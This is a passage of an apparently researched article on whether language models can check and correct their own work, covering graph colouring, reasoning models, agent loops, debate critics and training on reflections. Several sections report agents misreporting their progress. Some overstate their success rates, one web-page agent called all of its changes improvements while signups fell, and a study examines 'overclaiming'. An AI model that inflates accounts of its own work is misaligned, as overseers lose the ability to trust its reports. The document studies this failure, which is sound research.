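In a separate test of whether it could check graph colourings, GPT-4 rejected 113 of 118 correct solutions. At that rate, fewer than one of its 16 correct first answers would pass the first check, and the loop would go on to later, worse attempts. Its written criticism was also unreliable and often mentioned connections that the graph did not contain. Self-checking helped only in Blocksworld, where GPT-4 rejected 15% of correct plans.

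The last column shows that repeated guessing, with each answer checked by a reliable program, recovered most of the benefit without any feedback. Stechly and colleagues conclude that the content of criticism matters little. That fits three of the tasks, but in Blocksworld, naming the first faulty step raised the number of problems solved from 60 to 87. Precise feedback seems to help when the model already knows roughly how to do the task.

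Later work has tried to make the checking easier. The method in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (2025) asks the model to check whether the conditions for each action in its plan hold, instead of giving one overall verdict.

### Models trained to check their work

Reasoning models learn, through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, to write long chains of reasoning in which they often stop and reconsider. This happens within a single response, without a separate loop. In *From Emergence to Control*, Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) found that a small pre-trained model reconsidered its reasoning in about 0.6% of its answers to 500 mathematics problems, while a version trained on reasoning did so in nearly all of them. Strengthening the internal signal associated with reconsidering raised accuracy by up to 12% on some tests.

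However, a model can check its answers often and still rarely correct them. *First Try Matters* (2025) compared the first answer in a model's reasoning with the reflections that followed. Most reflections confirmed that answer, and usually less than 2% of them turned a wrong answer into a right one. The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones. Much of the benefit of their training must therefore come from the reasoning before the first answer.

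An added review still gives mixed results. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) tested one on 29 open models, including reasoning models, with yes-or-no reading questions, school mathematics and questions about cause and effect. The review lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 combinations of model and task. Four cases illustrate the break-even rule. The last column is r/(r + h), calculated from Zhang's counts.

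| Model and task | First accuracy | Right answers spoiled (h) | Wrong answers repaired (r) | Change in points | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 17% | 19.1% | 35.0% | +25.5 | 65% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B, mathematics | 80% | 4.2% | 48.1% | +6.5 | 92% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, reading | 89% | 5.4% | 35.0% | −1.1 | 87% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, mathematics | 92% | 2.5% | 27.3% | −0.3 | 91% |

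The two Llama models corrected the same share of their mistakes. The smaller one changed right answers to wrong ones more than three times as often as the larger, but still gained 25 points because it had so few right answers to begin with. Phi-4-reasoning-plus, a reasoning model, changed only one in 40 of its right answers to wrong ones, yet ended up slightly worse. Its result is less certain because a length limit cut off about half its reasoning.

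The wording of the request also affects accuracy. Zhang tried five instructions on the reading questions with 11 models. All five lowered average accuracy, and a neutral one lowered it the least. The more forceful requests to switch answers made more correct answers wrong than wrong answers correct.

The most favourable recent results come from problems whose solutions are easy to check. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) gave five models logic puzzles of this kind. Self-review raised Mistral Large's score from 34.6% to 65.0% and Gemini 3 Pro's from 97% to 100%, and hardly any right answers became wrong. On expert-level multiple-choice questions, an older model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, gained only about one point, because it made nearly as many right answers wrong as it corrected. In a word game with no single right answer, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced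 its first clue in about 99% of turns and scored lower than it had before review.

None of these tests includes the leading models of late 2026. Those models probably have better rates, but they also start from higher accuracy, where the break-even condition is stricter.

### Agents that stop too early

GPT-4 rejected too many correct colourings, but more recent agents tend to err by accepting wrong solutions. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) studied ten agents that work through a computer's command line. After producing a complete solution, they tried to verify it 99.5% of the time. When a check found an error, the error was real about 93% of the time. But many wrong solutions passed, and the agents repaired only about half of those they had correctly found to be wrong.

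These agents can run their programs and read the output, so they don't rely on memory alone. But they still choose what to test, and an agent that misunderstands the task is likely to test for the wrong thing.

Models also overestimate their own success. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), a Gemini agent that had finished its tasks estimated its success rate at 77%, but the actual rate was 22%. In *EmbodiedMonitor* (2026), eight models judged their progress while carrying out physical tasks, and in the later stages they overestimated how much they had completed by 10.6 to 22.0 points. A loop that ends when the model judges that it has succeeded will therefore often end too soon.

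*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) offers a possible cause of overclaiming. On easy training tasks, a model that reports finishing the work has usually done it, so training can't distinguish a model that aims to finish from one that aims to look finished. On hard tasks, the work takes much more effort, but claiming to have finished is still easy.

### A loop that mistakes losses for progress

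When tasks are separate, a wrong verdict affects only one of them. In a loop that runs for days, each accepted change becomes the starting point for the next, so wrong verdicts can build up. In July 2026, Park and Choi studied this in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* with an agent that edited a web page to get more people to sign up.

A simulator calculated the signups from properties of the page, such as its size, the length of its text, the number of steps and whether it had a clear button. The agent had no access to the simulator. In each cycle it proposed a change, and an evaluator decided whether to keep it or restore the previous version. The researchers used the same agent throughout and varied only the evaluator:

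- The first evaluator was the agent's own claim.
- The second was a stronger model that read all the files, the changes and its own past verdicts. Its instructions were to reject by default and to beware of decorative additions.
- The third was the simulator, which accepted a change only if signups rose.

Each version ran three times for six cycles, starting from about 33 signups. The table gives averages per run.

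| Evaluator | Changes accepted, of 6 | Accepted changes that didn't raise signups | Best signups | Final signups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent itself | 6.0 | 56% | 95.0 | 76.7 |
| A stronger model | 3.0 | 44% | 100.0 | 86.7 |
| The simulator | 2.7 | 0% (by design) | 113.0 | 113.0 |

The agent called its change an improvement in all 54 cycles, but signups did not rise in 56% of them. In one run where the agent judged its own changes, the first three raised signups from 33 to 104. The next three added customer quotes and an email field, and signups fell to 91, but the agent recorded all six changes as improvements.

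The stronger model was more discerning, but it still accepted a redesigned header that reduced signups by 23 and rejected 38% of the changes that would have helped. Its reasons were sensible by ordinary marketing standards. It could read the page, but nothing in the files showed how visitors would respond.

To test this explanation, Park and Choi gave the agent a second task with five visible requirements, such as an email field and a text of 40 to 80 words. The same model now accepted no unhelpful changes. When the agent judged itself, it still accepted every change, and half of them achieved nothing. So a competent judge is good enough when the evidence of success is visible, but the agent's own claims of success were useless in both tasks.

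The agent also needed very little information from the outside check. When the simulator reported only whether it had accepted the change, the average final result was 110.0, compared with 113.0 when it also reported numbers, which is no clear difference with three runs.

This is a small pilot with one agent model, and the size of the gap depends on the simulator's rules, which the researchers chose. They also changed their definition of an error. They had first planned to count only changes with exactly zero effect, but by that definition no evaluator made an error on the signup task, because every unhelpful change did harm. The simulator also rewarded removing an email confirmation step, which the stronger model had rejected because it would attract unverified signups, so an outside check can miss problems it doesn't measure.

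Park and Choi became interested in the problem because of a real web service that a similar loop ran for six weeks. The loop accepted all 57 cycles it evaluated, while visits, signups and payments stayed flat or at zero.

### Why the same diagnosis comes back

A model can repeat a wrong diagnosis even when an outside check reports the failure. Dixit and colleagues saw this in the Reflexion agent that kept writing about a tomato when its task involved a mug. When Ozer, Wang and colleagues (2025) reproduced Reflexion in *MAR*, the reflections often restated the faulty reasoning or defended it with more faulty reasoning, and on programming problems the model made the same off-by-one error several times.

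One cause is missing knowledge. A model that has wrongly learned that a Python range includes its last number will write the faulty loop and then miss the error on review. Tayal and colleagues make the general point that internal feedback can't supply information the model lacks. The other cause is the prompt, which contains the model's argument for its answer. A continuation that agrees with that argument is more likely than one that contradicts it, just as a failed attempt in the prompt makes the model more likely to repeat it.

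### Several critics

Several critics might notice problems that a single critic would miss. In Multi-Agent Reflexion, a method from Ozer and colleagues, an ordinary check first establishes that an attempt failed. Several critics then explain the failure. For questions about Wikipedia articles, they include one that demands evidence and one that looks for alternative explanations. The critics debate for up to two rounds, and a judge combines their views into one reflection for the next attempt.

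On 100 questions from HotPotQA, this raised accuracy from 44% with Reflexion to 47%. On the HumanEval programming problems, accuracy rose from 76.4% to 82.6%. The second gain is larger, but some of it may come from an extra attempt, because Ozer and colleagues describe a limit of two attempts per problem for their Reflexion replication and three for the new method. They also don't compare the method with plain retries that use the same amount of computation. Their check sometimes marked right answers wrong over small differences in wording, so the critics had to explain failures that hadn't happened.

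GPT-3.5 played every role, so the critics differed only in their instructions. Suppose each of four critics misses a certain mistake 40% of the time. If their errors were independent, all four would miss it about 2.6% of the time. If they all miss it for the same reason, they still miss it 40% of the time, and their agreement makes the wrong verdict look more convincing. Critics that share a model probably share most of their errors too.

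An experiment by Huang and colleagues supports this doubt. Three copies of GPT-3.5 that debated for two rounds, producing nine answers per problem, solved 83.0% of school mathematics problems, while a majority vote over nine independent answers solved 88.2%. According to Tayal and colleagues, current debate methods don't consistently beat simpler ones, and debate helps only when the models are really different.

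### Training on the model's own reflections

A reflection normally affects the model only while it is in the prompt. *Shockingly Simple Self-Retrospection Improves Agentic Models without RL* (Light, Cui and colleagues, 2026) instead uses reflections to train the model, which changes its weights and so goes beyond in-context learning. The agent attempts a software task, then writes an explanation of what it assumed, what the evidence showed and what it should have done. The model then learns to predict the words of that explanation, but is never trained directly on the actions. Later attempts have no reflections in the prompt.

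Qwen3.5-4B was tested on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues graded by running tests. It solved 44.2% before training and 49.2% after 20 updates with the new method. GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning method that favours the more successful of several attempts, reached 48.0% after 40 updates. The difference of six issues is too small to rank the two methods, but the new one needed about half the training time for the same number of updates. On a harder set, GRPO solved 25.3%, while the new method solved 26.8% according to the abstract and 29.0% according to the body of the paper.

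The most relevant result comes from a version in which the model never learned whether its attempt had passed the final tests. It also solved 49.2%. Real feedback still entered the process in two places, so the model was not relying only on its own judgement. The agent had run its own tests during each attempt, and their output was in the record it explained. The researchers had also selected the 767 training problems by checking which ones the untrained model sometimes solved and sometimes failed.

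The method also improved the model on two tasks where it had failed all 64 attempts at each before training. Training on explanations of those failures raised its success rate to 1.75% on one task and 3.29% on the other. GRPO can't learn from a group of attempts that all score zero, because none scores higher than the others.

Progress levelled off after about 20 updates, and Light and colleagues suspect that the explanations had become repetitive. They also warn that training can reinforce a mistaken explanation. The method does not filter explanations for quality, so the model can learn a wrong diagnosis that, without training, would have misled only a single retry.
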